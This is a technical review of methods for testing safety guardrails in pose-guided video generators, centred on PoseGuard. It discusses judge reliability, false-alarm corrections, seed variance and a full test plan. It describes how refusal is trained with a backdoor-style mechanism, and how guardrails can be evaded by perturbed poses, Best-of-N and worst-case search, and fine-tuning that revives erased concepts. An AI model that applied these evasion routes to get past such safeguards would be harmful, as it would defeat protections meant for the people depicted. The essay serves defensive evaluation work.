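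Scoring needs a separate rule for damaged outputs. Dong and colleagues count a protection as successful if the edit doesn't match the instruction or if the picture is too degraded to use. Two vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge each picture separately, and it counts as a success only if both rate it as one. *SPIN* (2026) applies the same rule with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. Because these two models come from different developers, they are probably less likely than the two Gemini models to make the same mistakes.

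In a guardrail test, this rule would count a video as blocked only if both judges label it as blocked. This reduces the risk of missing a leak but overstates the number of leaks. If each judge recognises 95% of properly blocked videos and their errors are independent, the rule counts almost 10% of those videos as leaks.

### When the judge is wrong

AI judges are usually checked against people, but people also disagree with each other. Dong and colleagues had three people assess 150 of the edited pictures. Two people gave the same overall verdict 76% of the time, and a person and an AI judge agreed 74% of the time. The researchers conclude that the AI judges are a reliable substitute for people. That seems generous, since two judges who each said "success" at random for 70% of the pictures would agree on 58%.

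*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges of text models with far more data. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee accuracy, since they were nearly unanimous but wrong on some kinds of request.

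The accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary responses, because the set contains only hard cases that the first judge had already flagged. The study also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

False alarms distort results most when a test makes many attempts per input. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe videos, and a tester counts a failure whenever any of 50 tries is flagged, a perfect guardrail will appear to fail on $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%, of inputs. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. It appeared to be the strongest attack in one comparison, but became the weakest once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really were harmful.

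Medical testing has a standard correction for errors in both directions. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of real leaks and a share $f$ of safe outputs. If the true leak rate is $p$, the flagged share $q$ should be $sp+f(1-p)$, which gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If a judge catches 90% of leaks, wrongly flags 5% of safe videos, and flags 8% of all outputs, then the true leak rate is about 3.5% and roughly 60% of the flags are false. Multiplying the flag rate by the judge's precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the leaks the judge missed, so it gives a slightly lower rate of 3.2%.

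This correction works only if $s$ and $f$ hold for the outputs under test, and perturbation can change both. *UnsafeBench* (2024) made small adversarial changes to images that safety classifiers had labelled correctly. Conventional classifiers then labelled only 29% to 51% of the images correctly. Classifiers built on vision-language models were the most robust. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests four text judges on restyled and deliberately modified outputs, and reports misses and false alarms separately, as the correction requires.

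In a pose test, changing the skeleton may indirectly alter the image the judge scores by putting the figure at the edge of the frame, tilting it or smearing its hands. The judge may then miss a salute that it would recognise in a centred figure, and it may also raise more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate in the example rises from 5% to 8%, the flagged share rises from 8% to 10.9% even though the guardrail behaves as before.

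People have already labelled the unguarded videos to check that each changed input is still restricted. Those labels can also show how accurate the judge is at each size of change. The unguarded videos don't include partial refusals, such as a half-darkened video, so people should also label a sample of the guarded outputs.

The judge should also be independent of whatever trained the guardrail. Otherwise the model could learn to produce images that the judge wrongly passes. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used one nudity classifier, NudeNet, to guide the erasure of nudity from image models and a different one, Open-NSFW2, to score the results. People also checked 2,000 images for each of ten methods, and the paper reports that their assessments closely matched the automated scores.

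### Flips towards leaking and flips towards false refusal

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs for which the guardrail's decision changes after perturbation. It can reveal instability that doesn't show up in the leak rate. Suppose 10 of 100 restricted inputs leak before a perturbation and 10 leak after it. If the same ten leak both times, the flip rate is 0%. If eight of them are now blocked and eight others leak, the flip rate is 16%, but the leak rate is still 10%.

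With correct labels, a tester can tell corrections from new mistakes, as *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* does for part of its data. For a generator, it is worth also separating the two kinds of new mistake, because they harm different people:

| Policy on the input | Before the change | After the change | Kind of flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Blocked | Leaked | Towards leaking |
| Restricted | Leaked | Blocked | Correction |
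| Allowed | Let through | Blocked | Towards false refusal |
| Allowed | Blocked | Let through | Correction |

A flip rate of 5% could consist entirely of leaks or entirely of false refusals, so the flip rate alone is not enough to compare two guardrails.

Testing the same inputs before and after the change also measures the difference in leak rate more precisely than testing two separate sets. Suppose 12 of 100 restricted inputs start to leak and 3 stop, so the leak rate rises from 10% to 19%. The standard error of this 9-point rise is 3.8 points if the tester compares each input's results before and after the change. With two unrelated sets of 100 inputs and the same leak rates, it would be 4.9 points. By the usual rule of about two standard errors, the rise would be statistically significant only in the paired test.

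### Why one random seed is not enough

Random sampling alone can cause a flip. If an input leaks in 10% of runs, two runs of the unchanged input with independent seeds will give different outcomes 18% of the time ($2\times0.1\times0.9$). The tester needs to know this background rate to interpret the flip rate after a perturbation.

Komaei Koma and colleagues measured how much concept erasure depends on the seed. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which various existing methods had tried to remove nudity, and gave them 200 prompts, first with one fixed seed per prompt and then with 20. They then looked only at the prompts that had seemed safe with the fixed seed. With new seeds, the same prompts produced nudity in 1% to 55% of the images, depending on the method.

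One seed was enough to estimate the average failure rate but not to show that a particular prompt was safe. For an erasure method called ESD, 14.0% of images failed with one seed and 12.75% with 20.

If a case counts only when the guardrail blocks the unchanged input, a tester who checks this with one seed may select inputs that were blocked by luck. Some of them will leak on the next run even without a perturbation, and the tester will wrongly attribute those leaks to the perturbation. To avoid this, the tester can select inputs with one set of seeds, then run both the unchanged and changed versions with a fresh set. Only the difference in how often the two versions leak is evidence about the perturbation.

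Running more seeds on each input can't replace testing more inputs. Images from the same prompt resemble one another more than images from different prompts do, so 4,000 images from 200 prompts, with 20 images each, contain less information than 4,000 independent trials. If the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt is 0.5, the 4,000 images contain about as much information as 380 independent trials.

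### Average case, worst case and search

Even with perfect judges and plenty of seeds, the result depends on how the tester chooses changes within the budget. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed this for image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, and tried four ways of choosing among them. The table gives the share of images that ordinary classifiers still labelled correctly on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photos.

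| How the change was chosen | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 76% |
| One random change | 61% | 63% |
| Gradient search | 63% | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 20% | 48% |
| Worst on a grid | 3% | 31% |

The same CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of 61% or 3%, depending on the test. One test used a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles to make 775 versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got every version right. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a finer grid of 7,500 changes lowered accuracy only slightly further, so a coarse grid seems to come close to the true worst case when only three numbers vary.

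The gradient search did surprisingly badly, finding fewer failures in 200 steps than ten random guesses did. It starts with a random change and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the classifier's error. This works well when the attacker can alter every pixel, but for rotations and shifts the error has many small peaks, and the search got stuck on them. A guardrail may therefore survive a sophisticated search only because the search was poor, and checking it against random guesses takes little compute.

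These classifiers are old, and they label images rather than block poses. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail, but the gaps may differ in size.

For skeletons, a grid is practical only within a small family of changes. Shifts and rotations again need three numbers, but trying five angles for each of eight joints gives 390,625 combinations. Video is also slow to generate. Wang and colleagues report about 4.7 seconds per frame, so testing a grid of 775 changes to a single 24-frame clip would take about 24 hours with one seed. For larger families, the tester has to settle for the worst result among a stated number of random changes, or use a search.

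Because the generator is random, a point can look like the worst case by chance. If every point on a 775-point grid has the same 2% leak rate, at least one will almost certainly leak and look like a weak spot. The tester should pick the worst point with one set of seeds and measure its leak rate again with another.

A search is much more effective when it can use the guardrail's internal score or weights than when the system returns only "blocked" or "allowed". Searches also tend to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the guardrail's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, some attacks used a judge's score as feedback, but their outputs did not become consistently more harmful as the optimisation went on. The final verdict should therefore come from people, or at least from a judge not used in the search.

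Recent studies often report more than one kind of trial. Komaei Koma and colleagues, for example, tested their erased models with random seeds, an attack that needs access to the model's weights, and an attack that doesn't. A test report should give the number of tries and the kind of access for each result, because finding no leaks in ten tries is weaker evidence than finding none in 10,000.

### What a small number of trials can show

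Suppose a tester runs 50 independent trials and sees no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\%.$$

A quick approximation for any number of trials $n$ without a leak is $3/n$, which gives 6% here.

If each try has a 2% chance of producing a leak, a user who makes 50 independent tries has a chance of $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of getting at least one. The next table shows how many leak-free trials a tester needs for a given upper bound on the leak rate, and how likely a persistent user would be to get at least one leak if the true rate were at that bound.

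| Independent trials without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a leak in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

So a clean result in 50 trials is compatible with a guardrail that would almost certainly fail within the next 50.

The calculation for repeated tries assumes that every input has the same leak rate. An average of 2% could also mean that 2% of inputs always leak and the rest never do. Someone who keeps resubmitting one randomly chosen input would then have only a 2% chance of success, even after 50 tries. Running several seeds per input shows which case is closer to the truth. The confidence bound applies only to inputs and changes like those in the test, not to unusual ones found by deliberate search.

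### A complete test plan

The following plan is for testing a guardrail inside a pose-guided video model whose unguarded version is also available. The numbers are one reasonable choice, and the tester should set them before seeing any results.

**Inputs.** The test starts with 60 restricted pose sequences that the guardrail's developers did not use in training, and 60 allowed sequences, each matched to a restricted one. Each pair has its own reference photo. The unguarded model must turn every restricted sequence into a restricted video. The tester runs the guarded model on the unchanged sequences with five seeds and reports how many restricted ones leak as a measure of coverage. The tester then replaces the sequences that leaked before starting the perturbation test.

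**Families and budgets.** Test each family of changes alone, at five sizes:

| Family | Sizes |
|---|---|
| Shift | 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the frame width |
| Change of scale | 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40% |
| Rotation of the whole figure | 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 degrees |
| Bend at one joint | 5, 10, 20, 30 and 45 degrees |
| Change of limb length | 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30% |
| Keypoint noise | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times each joint's OKS tolerance ($s\,k_i$) |
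| Missing keypoints | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 joints |
| Faster playback | 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the original speed |

Each input and its matched partner should share a single random draw of the direction of the change and the affected joints. The joint angles go up to 45 degrees because ordinary pose-estimation software already misjudges elbows by 20 to 30 degrees. Separate families of changes are necessary because resistance to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Engstrom and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained to resist pixel changes scored 1% on their grid of rotations and shifts, while an ordinary one scored 26%.

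The test uses the same five new seeds for every version of an input, including the unchanged one. With 40 changed versions and one unchanged version of each of 120 inputs, this makes 24,600 guarded videos. One unguarded video per version adds 4,920. At 24 frames per video and the speed that Wang and colleagues report, the whole set takes about 925 hours on one graphics card, or a little over a day on 32.

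Human judges first label the videos generated without the guardrail, perhaps using an angle rule for the clear cases. If a change to an input has made its gesture harmless, they move that input to the allowed group.

Two vision-language models from different developers then label every guarded video as restricted, allowed or unrecognisable. People review every video that either model labels restricted and every video where the two labels differ. From the videos made from restricted inputs, they also review a random 300 that both models rate as safe. If none of the 300 contains a leak, probably fewer than 1% of such videos do.

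The tester can keep reviewers blind to the source of each video by following the human evaluation in *SceneTether* (2026), which presents a system that animates still images. *SceneTether* picked scenes at random with a fixed seed, showed raters anonymised videos in synchronised players, and let them declare a tie.

Each family should have a plot of the leak rate and the false-refusal rate against the size of the change, starting with the unchanged input at zero. A third line should show the share of originally restricted inputs that are still restricted. The error bars should come from repeatedly resampling whole inputs together with all their seeds, as *SceneTether* does with whole scenes, because resampling single videos would make the results look too precise.

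If none of the 60 restricted inputs at a point on a curve leaks with any seed, resampling gives an error bar of zero width. The exact 95% upper bound is better here because up to 4.9% of such inputs could still leak in a test with five seeds. If bending a joint leaves only 20 inputs restricted, the bound rises to 13.9%. With 40 points on the curves, one or two of these 95% bounds may be wrong by chance.

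If leaks stay rare but false refusals rise with noise, the guardrail is probably reacting to the noise rather than the gesture. If leaks rise while videos generated without the guardrail still clearly show the restricted gesture, the guardrail has failed to recognise a gesture that the generator can still produce.

The final test runs an automated search on 20 of the restricted inputs, with up to 200 tries per input, within the range where the unguarded output stays restricted. A plot then shows how the share of inputs with a human-confirmed leak changes with the number of tries. For comparison, the test also applies 200 random changes to each input. If the search finds no more leaks than the random changes do, it is probably too weak to count as a test of deliberate evasion.

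## How refusal is trained into a pose-guided model, and what its perturbation tests found

PoseGuard uses the mechanism of a *backdoor* attack for protection. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small mark on the input, with an output the attacker chooses. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues use forbidden poses as the triggers and a black frame or a blurred copy of the reference photo as the output.

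A guardrail needs a broad trigger because it should block every version of a salute, whoever performs it, whereas an attacker usually wants a narrow one that nobody will set off by accident. Perturbation tests are one way to find out how broad the trained trigger is.

### The loss and its two terms

The developer takes a working animation model and continues its training on a mixture of ordinary and unsafe poses. The loss is

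$$L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(p))\rVert_2^2\big]}_{\text{quality}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)},t,\tau(p_i))\rVert_2^2\big]}_{\text{safety}}$$

The quality term is the ordinary diffusion loss, where $p$ is an allowed pose, $\tau$ is the model's existing pose encoder and $z_t$ is a noisy version of the real frame. The safety term repeats the calculation for each of $N$ unsafe poses $p_i$, but $z_t^{(i)}$ is a noisy version of the safe image. To train on a salute, the software encodes a black frame as the safe image, adds noise, and trains the network to predict that noise when given the salute's skeleton. If the network has learned this pairing, then given a salute at generation, it removes noise until a black frame is left.

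This process has no separate yes-or-no decision and no threshold to adjust, so the output can fall somewhere between a normal video and a black one. The paper's additional pictures include heavily distorted frames as well as nearly black ones, and a distorted frame may still show the gesture.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, but the paper gives no value for it. The formula also adds up the safety terms instead of averaging them, so 32 unsafe poses would count 32 times as much as one unless the developer lowers $\lambda$.

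The bigger gap for robustness is in the training data. The allowed poses come from fashion videos, and the paper describes no training on harmless poses that closely resemble forbidden ones. The loss specifies the correct output only for fashion poses and the listed unsafe poses, so the output for a wave that looks a bit like a salute depends on how the network generalises.

### Cheaper updates with LoRA

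Full fine-tuning changes all the weights of the denoising network. The cheaper version freezes them, trains a LoRA correction of rank 4, and drops the quality term:

$$L_{\text{LoRA}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)},t,\tau(p_i))\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The correction applies to every input, not only unsafe ones, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee the preserved quality on normal data that Wang and colleagues claim. When the safe image is a black frame, a model that turned every skeleton into a black frame would score perfectly on this loss. The small size of the correction may limit the damage, but nothing in the loss prevents it. In their test of different ranks, raising the rank from 4 to 64 improved suppression slightly and cut SSIM on allowed poses from 0.85 to 0.58, which fits this explanation.

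A third version trains one LoRA correction per pose and adds them together when the model runs:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i B_iA_i$$

If someone discovers a new unsafe pose, the developer can train one more correction and add it to the sum without retraining the rest. The weights $\alpha_i$ start at $1/N$, so each of ten corrections acts at a tenth of its trained strength. The paper says tuning the weights improves the defence further, but gives no numbers for this.

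### The poses and the model

The researchers collected images of 50 unsafe poses from Wikipedia, Google Search, Civitai (a site for sharing image models and their output) and a fourth site, and extracted the skeletons with DWPose. The collection has three categories: discriminatory poses such as kneeling and offensive salutes, imitations of copyright-sensitive celebrity images, and sexually suggestive poses. Fifty examples are few for categories this broad, though the researchers call the collection "balanced and comprehensive".

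The paper defines an unsafe pose by the risk of the resulting video, but the training ties refusal to the skeleton. A guardrail trained to block a kneeling figure will presumably block a kneeling gardener too. The paper's additional pictures cover "any other poses" that a developer might want to block. This makes the method flexible, but it also shows that the training will attach a refusal to a pose whether or not the pose is harmful.

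Allowed poses come from UBC-Fashion, which has 500 training videos and 100 test videos of people displaying clothes. *UniAnimate* (2024), a paper on another animation model, describes the videos' backgrounds as simple and clean. The protected model is Moore-AnimateAnyone, a public reimplementation of Animate Anyone.

### Coverage against quality

The table shows the main results when the safe image is a black frame. The "allowed" columns give SSIM for fashion videos, where higher is better. The "unsafe" columns give SSIM between the guarded and unguarded outputs for unsafe poses, where lower means stronger suppression. The unmodified model scores 0.885 on allowed poses.

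| Unsafe poses in training | Full fine-tuning, allowed | Full fine-tuning, unsafe | LoRA, allowed | LoRA, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.872 | 0.085 | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.061 | 0.848 | 0.349 |
| 8 | 0.883 | 0.101 | 0.784 | 0.388 |
| 16 | 0.860 | 0.125 | 0.759 | 0.303 |
| 32 | 0.865 | 0.248 | 0.512 | 0.279 |

Full fine-tuning keeps SSIM on allowed videos near 0.87 throughout, though suppression is clearly weaker with 32 poses than with four. LoRA does much worse. At 32 poses, SSIM on allowed videos falls to 0.51, and FVD (a distance between the statistics of generated and real videos, where lower is better) rises to 1,161, compared with 284 for the unmodified model. The 32-pose result makes it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' description of the LoRA results as staying within practical limits.

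As the number of poses rises from 8 to 32, LoRA suppression gets slightly stronger, but quality on allowed poses drops sharply. We would expect this if the correction were learning to damage every output instead of recognising the unsafe poses. The paper reports no false-refusal rate, so we can't tell how many of the damaged fashion videos were blocked.

Combining separately trained corrections weakens suppression as their number grows. Similarity to the unguarded output rises from 0.09 with one correction to 0.17 with four, 0.30 with eight and 0.40 with ten. The obvious explanation is that averaging the corrections dilutes each one. Averaging identical corrections would not weaken them, so the weakening suggests that each is partly specific to the pose it was trained on. Combining eight corrections still suppressed unsafe poses somewhat better than training one correction on eight poses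 (similarity of 0.30 against 0.39), but quality on allowed poses was lower (0.73 against 0.78).

The good results for full fine-tuning also need some caution, because the allowed training data and the test videos both appear to come from UBC-Fashion. Extra training on fashion videos should improve a model's fashion videos with or without a guardrail. *UniAnimate* reports that the FVD of an older model, DreamPose, improved from 280 to 239 after fine-tuning on this dataset. In the PoseGuard results, four of the five fully fine-tuned models have a better FVD than the unmodified model. Refusal training alone can't easily explain this. A fairer baseline would be the same model fine-tuned on the same fashion videos without the safety term. The guardrail could reduce video quality more than the table suggests.

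The quality scores are also mixed. FID, which compares the statistics of individual generated frames with those of real frames, worsens from 16.9 to 28.6 after full fine-tuning on just one unsafe pose.

The guardrail adds no running time, as expected when only the values of the weights change, but a blocked request takes as long as a normal one.

### Why the PSNR columns are unusable

The overflow fault in the DisCo evaluation code probably inflated PoseGuard's PSNR values. The unmodified model scores 35.8 decibels on UBC-Fashion. *RAIN* (2024), a real-time animation system, attributes values above 30 on this dataset to that fault, and shows that the faulty calculation would raise its own score from 23.99 to 37.20. *UniAnimate* reports 37.92 with the overflow and 27.56 without it.

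One of PoseGuard's own results also suggests that PSNR was computed with 8-bit overflow. In an experiment that blocks particular reference photos, SSIM between the guarded and unguarded outputs is 0.001, meaning almost no similarity. Yet PSNR is 32.7 decibels, which would mean a typical difference of only 6 brightness levels out of 255. For ordinary pictures, these values can hardly both be right. With 8-bit overflow, however, a black pixel and a pure white one count as differing by a single level, since $255^2=65{,}025$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 256. A black frame would then score as very similar to a picture with a large white background. The paper's conclusions don't depend on PSNR alone, so it is simplest to ignore the PSNR columns.

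### Did the tests use new poses?

The researchers do not say whether the unsafe test poses differed from the training poses, but the results suggest that they were the same. One model learned to refuse a single pose and scored 0.085. If the researchers had tested it on all 50 poses, that score would have required it to suppress 49 poses it had never seen. It would have had to either generalise remarkably well from one example or suppress nearly everything unusual. The researchers much more likely tested it only on the pose they had trained it on.

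A model that blocks its own training examples may still fail to block the same salute performed by someone with longer arms or filmed from another angle. The researchers had 50 poses and trained on at most 32, so at least 18 were available for a held-out test.

### Shifts, scaling and rotation

The perturbation test applies three transformations to unsafe poses. Here are the published results, without PSNR:

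| Change to the skeleton | SSIM to unguarded output (lower = stronger suppression) | LPIPS to unguarded output (higher = stronger suppression) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.616 |
| Translation | 0.046 | 0.573 |
| Scaling | 0.055 | 0.621 |
| Rotation | 0.018 | 0.569 |

In all four rows, the guarded model's output is on average very different from the unguarded model's, which is evidence of some robustness. If a slight rotation had switched the guardrail off for most poses, the two models' videos would have looked alike and SSIM would have been far higher.

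The paper doesn't state how large the transformations were, which makes it harder to judge how much robustness the tests show. A shift of two pixels and a shift of a quarter of the frame would both count as "translation". The paper also doesn't say how many poses or random seeds each row covers, or which version of the model was tested. The scores for unchanged poses don't match any model in the main results, so the reader can't tell whether the tested model blocks one pose or 32. This matters because suppression varied a lot with the number of blocked poses.

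Rotation is the most informative of the three transformations because the model had probably seen something like translation, and perhaps scaling, during training. Wang and colleagues point out that training used only random cropping, which suggests that the model had to generalise to all three, but cropping moves the figure relative to the edges of the frame and also enlarges it if the software then resizes the crop to full size. Translation should be easy for this kind of network anyway, since its pose encoder applies the same small filters at every position.

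Rotation lowers SSIM from 0.052 to 0.018, which suggests stronger suppression, but it also lowers LPIPS, which suggests weaker suppression. Translation produces the same conflict. Both scores compare the guarded video with the unguarded one, which also changes when the skeleton rotates, so the lower SSIM may only mean that a tilted figure looks less like a black frame than an upright one does. Without error bars, it seems best to treat the four rows as roughly equal.

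An average similarity also can't be converted into a leak rate. An average of 0.05 could come from a guardrail that darkens every video almost completely, or from one that blacks out 19 videos out of 20 (each scoring about 0) and lets the twentieth through unchanged (scoring 1). For the ten combined corrections, which average 0.40, the second case would mean four leaks in ten. The truth is probably a mixture of partial and complete suppression, but the published averages don't rule out either extreme.

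The paper also has no worst-case search, although a good average can hide many failures, as it did for the image classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues studied. This omission is odd because the paper's threat model assumes that the adversary has the model's inference code, and so can run the model as often as they like and keep the one successful video.

### Bent limbs and mixed sequences

In the experiment most relevant to whether refusal depends on a pose's meaning, the researchers adjusted the limb angles of unsafe skeletons by hand. The model still suppressed the pose after small adjustments, but it produced a normal video when the adjustments were large enough to remove the offensive meaning. The paper presents this as evidence that PoseGuard is robust and avoids false refusals, though it reports the experiment in only a few sentences and some pictures.

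That is the right behaviour, but a much simpler guardrail would behave the same way. A network that had only memorised the listed skeletons, and blacked out anything within a certain distance of them, would also block small adjustments and allow large ones, regardless of what the poses mean.

The paper does not report two kinds of test that would separate the explanations. One is a small change that makes the gesture harmless, such as a slight drop of the forearm that turns a salute into a wave. The other is a large change in the joint angles that leaves the gesture offensive, such as a salute by a person who is sitting instead of standing. A model that relied on a memorised distance would give the wrong answer in both cases.

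It also gives no angles, number of cases or independent labels. The researchers apparently judged for themselves when a pose had lost its "risky semantics". If they looked at the model's output first, they could easily have placed the boundary wherever the model did. There is no sign that this happened, but blind labelling would have ruled it out.

A separate set of pictures shows skeletons that change continuously, with unsafe poses inserted into otherwise normal sequences. The paper says the model handles the transitional frames. These sequences are closer to real use than a single held pose, because most gestures last only part of a video. But pictures can't show whether the model refuses in the right frames throughout a video. A viewer may recognise a salute from the rising arm, before the arm reaches the position that triggers refusal. The model also shares information between frames,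 so one blocked frame could darken its neighbours, or normal neighbours could weaken the refusal. To measure this, a tester would record when refusal starts and stops in each video and compare those times with the frames that annotators label as restricted.

### What the blurred target reveals

A further experiment uses a blurred copy of the reference photo as the safe image instead of a black frame. This appears to work much better for LoRA. With 32 unsafe poses, SSIM on allowed videos is 0.869, compared with 0.512 for the black target, and FVD is 292, compared with 1,161. The likely reason is that a blurred photo is much closer to the model's normal output, so the correction can be smaller and does less harm when it also affects allowed poses.

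Judged by its similarity to the unguarded output, though, the blurred version looks like a failure:

| Unsafe poses in training | SSIM to unguarded output | LPIPS to unguarded output | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.325 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.798 | 0.289 | 0.958 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.326 | 0.980 |
| 32 | 0.765 | 0.343 | 0.980 |

An SSIM of 0.79 is about twice that of the ten combined corrections, whose suppression had weakened noticeably. Yet PSR, a success score the paper does not define, is close to 1. Both scores can be high because the blurred photo and the unguarded video show the same person against the same background, so most of the frame matches even when the forbidden pose is gone. If PSR measures whether the pose appears, it is more useful than SSIM, and the robustness test should have reported it too.

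PSR is probably the share of cases blocked, but the number of cases is unclear. A PSR of 0.980 would fit 49 out of 50 cases, but 0.958 can't come from 50 cases and would fit 23 out of 24. Even if 49 of 50 unsafe inputs were blocked, the true leak rate could plausibly be as high as 9% at 95% confidence. We also don't know whether a person or a program judged whether each case was blocked.

The two distance scores also disagree elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned both the denoising network and the network that processes the reference photo, SSIM on unsafe poses rose from 0.061 to 0.213, suggesting weaker suppression, while LPIPS rose from 0.533 to 0.556, suggesting stronger suppression. They chose to tune only the denoising network, which is reasonable because it takes less compute, but a count of leaks would have been a better basis for the choice.

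### Blocking photos and facial expressions

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to reference photos, training the model to refuse four particular photos whatever the pose. Suppression was very strong, with an SSIM of 0.001, compared with 0.061 for four poses. They attribute this to the amount of identity information in a photo. But the training also degraded allowed videos more, with an FVD of 522, compared with 282 for the pose version.

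They present this as a way to prevent impersonation. To do that, the guardrail has to recognise the person and not just the photo, since an impersonator can usually find another picture. The published scores don't include tests on other photos of the same people, or on the same photos after cropping or compression.

*DORMANT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier defence that adds protective noise to a photo before its owner publishes it, without changing the model. This helps only people who protect their photos in advance, and it does not restrict the choice of pose, as the PoseGuard paper points out. But Zhou and colleagues tested their defence on eight animation methods and four datasets, while PoseGuard's measurements come from one pose-guided model. The PoseGuard paper discusses DORMANT but does not compare the two defences experimentally.

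For the facial extension, the researchers fine-tuned the denoising network of AniPortrait, the landmark-guided model, in the same way and report that this suppresses harmful expressions. Their evidence is pictures, with no scores and no test of shifted landmarks. This is a serious gap because small displacements matter more in a face than in a body. A guardrail could easily block one sneer but miss the same sneer on a wider mouth, or it could block an ordinary frown. The paper provides no basis for estimating how often either error would occur.

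Both models also use the older convolutional denoising network rather than a transformer. *Anti-I2V*, a method that protects photos from video generators, reports that most defences in its own field also target the older networks, and that their effect on transformers is largely unknown. The PoseGuard loss would work with either architecture, but the robustness results might not carry over, because a transformer lacks the sliding filters that help a convolutional network handle shifted inputs.

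### Tamper resistance without a tampering test

People routinely fine-tune the open models they download, but none of the PoseGuard experiments test the claim of tamper resistance by training the guarded model further.

Eight months before the paper appeared, *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that content suppressed in text-to-image models can reappear after fine-tuning on harmless data. Users may cause this without intending to or noticing.

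In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) later tested whether fine-tuning revives erased concepts. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which four existing methods had tried to remove golf balls or Van Gogh's style, and fine-tuned them on other subjects in ten stages, starting with those closest to the erased concept. They counted a concept as revived when an image classifier recognised it in at least 30% of cases and a score for how well the image matched the text came close to the original model's.

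Three of the seven erasures that had initially worked later failed. In the worst case, the model generated golf balls again after training on only 50 images. The other four erasures lasted through all ten stages. Aladawi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to which weights each method changes. The most fragile method changed the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, so later training could directly reverse the erasure. PoseGuard's full fine-tuning changes the whole denoising network, including those weights, which makes it more like the fragile method than the robust ones.

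Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used a milder kind of fine-tuning. They removed guns from an image model, then taught it to draw a particular dog from four photos. They measured the attack success rate, which is how often the erased concept can still be produced. It rose from 0.02 to 0.24 for the erasure method ESD, but only from 0.08 to 0.10 for another method, UCE. It rose from 0 to 0.06 for their own method, which avoids changing the parts of the network that stay most stable during fine-tuning. They note that no existing method of this kind has a general guarantee against deliberate retraining on the erased concept.

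These studies concern text prompts, and PoseGuard may behave differently. Erasure methods are meant to remove a concept altogether, while PoseGuard trains the model to associate certain skeletons with a safe image. I expect that association to be fairly vulnerable, because ordinary fine-tuning rewards an animation model for following the skeleton, which the refusal suppresses. But harmless training videos might contain no poses close enough to the unsafe ones to disturb the association. One could test this by fine-tuning the guarded model on ordinary dance videos and measuring the leak rate at intervals, much as Aladawi and colleagues did for images.

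Modular updates also conflict with tamper resistance. The combined LoRA version lets a developer add protection against a new pose later, but someone who has already downloaded the model doesn't have to install the update. This problem doesn't arise on a hosted service, but the operator could also use ordinary filters there.

### Later work

As of December 2026, PoseGuard appears to have no published replication, direct successor or public code. The researchers offer the unsafe poses on request, subject to ethical review, so another team could repeat the tests after retraining the model. So far, the evidence on perturbed poses is a single set of averages reported by the guardrail's developers.

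Related projects address some of the limits of a list of poses. In *Human Motion Unlearning*, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025) worked on models that turn text into body movement. They built a benchmark of toxic motions from two large motion datasets and found such motions hard to remove because harmless motions can be combined into harmful ones. Their example is a kick, which combines drawing back a leg and swinging it. A guardrail that checks each pose against a list could miss the kick if no single pose in it is on the list. Their method replaces selected codes in the model's internal representation of movement, without retraining.

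*Pulling The REINS* (2026) uses an existing safety classifier to find a direction in a video model's activations that separates safe from unsafe generations, then steers the activations towards the safe side during generation. The classifier supplies the distinction between safe and unsafe, so the method doesn't need a list of every forbidden pose. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model can omit the steering.

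Resolving the kneeling gardener problem requires information that a skeleton doesn't contain. *CSF* (2026) filters the output of motion generators for humanoid robots based on the command and on the people and objects the robot perceives around it. It can therefore allow a movement in one scene and block the same movement in another. The equivalent for an animation model would be to evaluate the skeleton together with the reference photo. PoseGuard's training could in principle include such combinations, but the paper treats unsafe poses and unsafe photos as separate problems.

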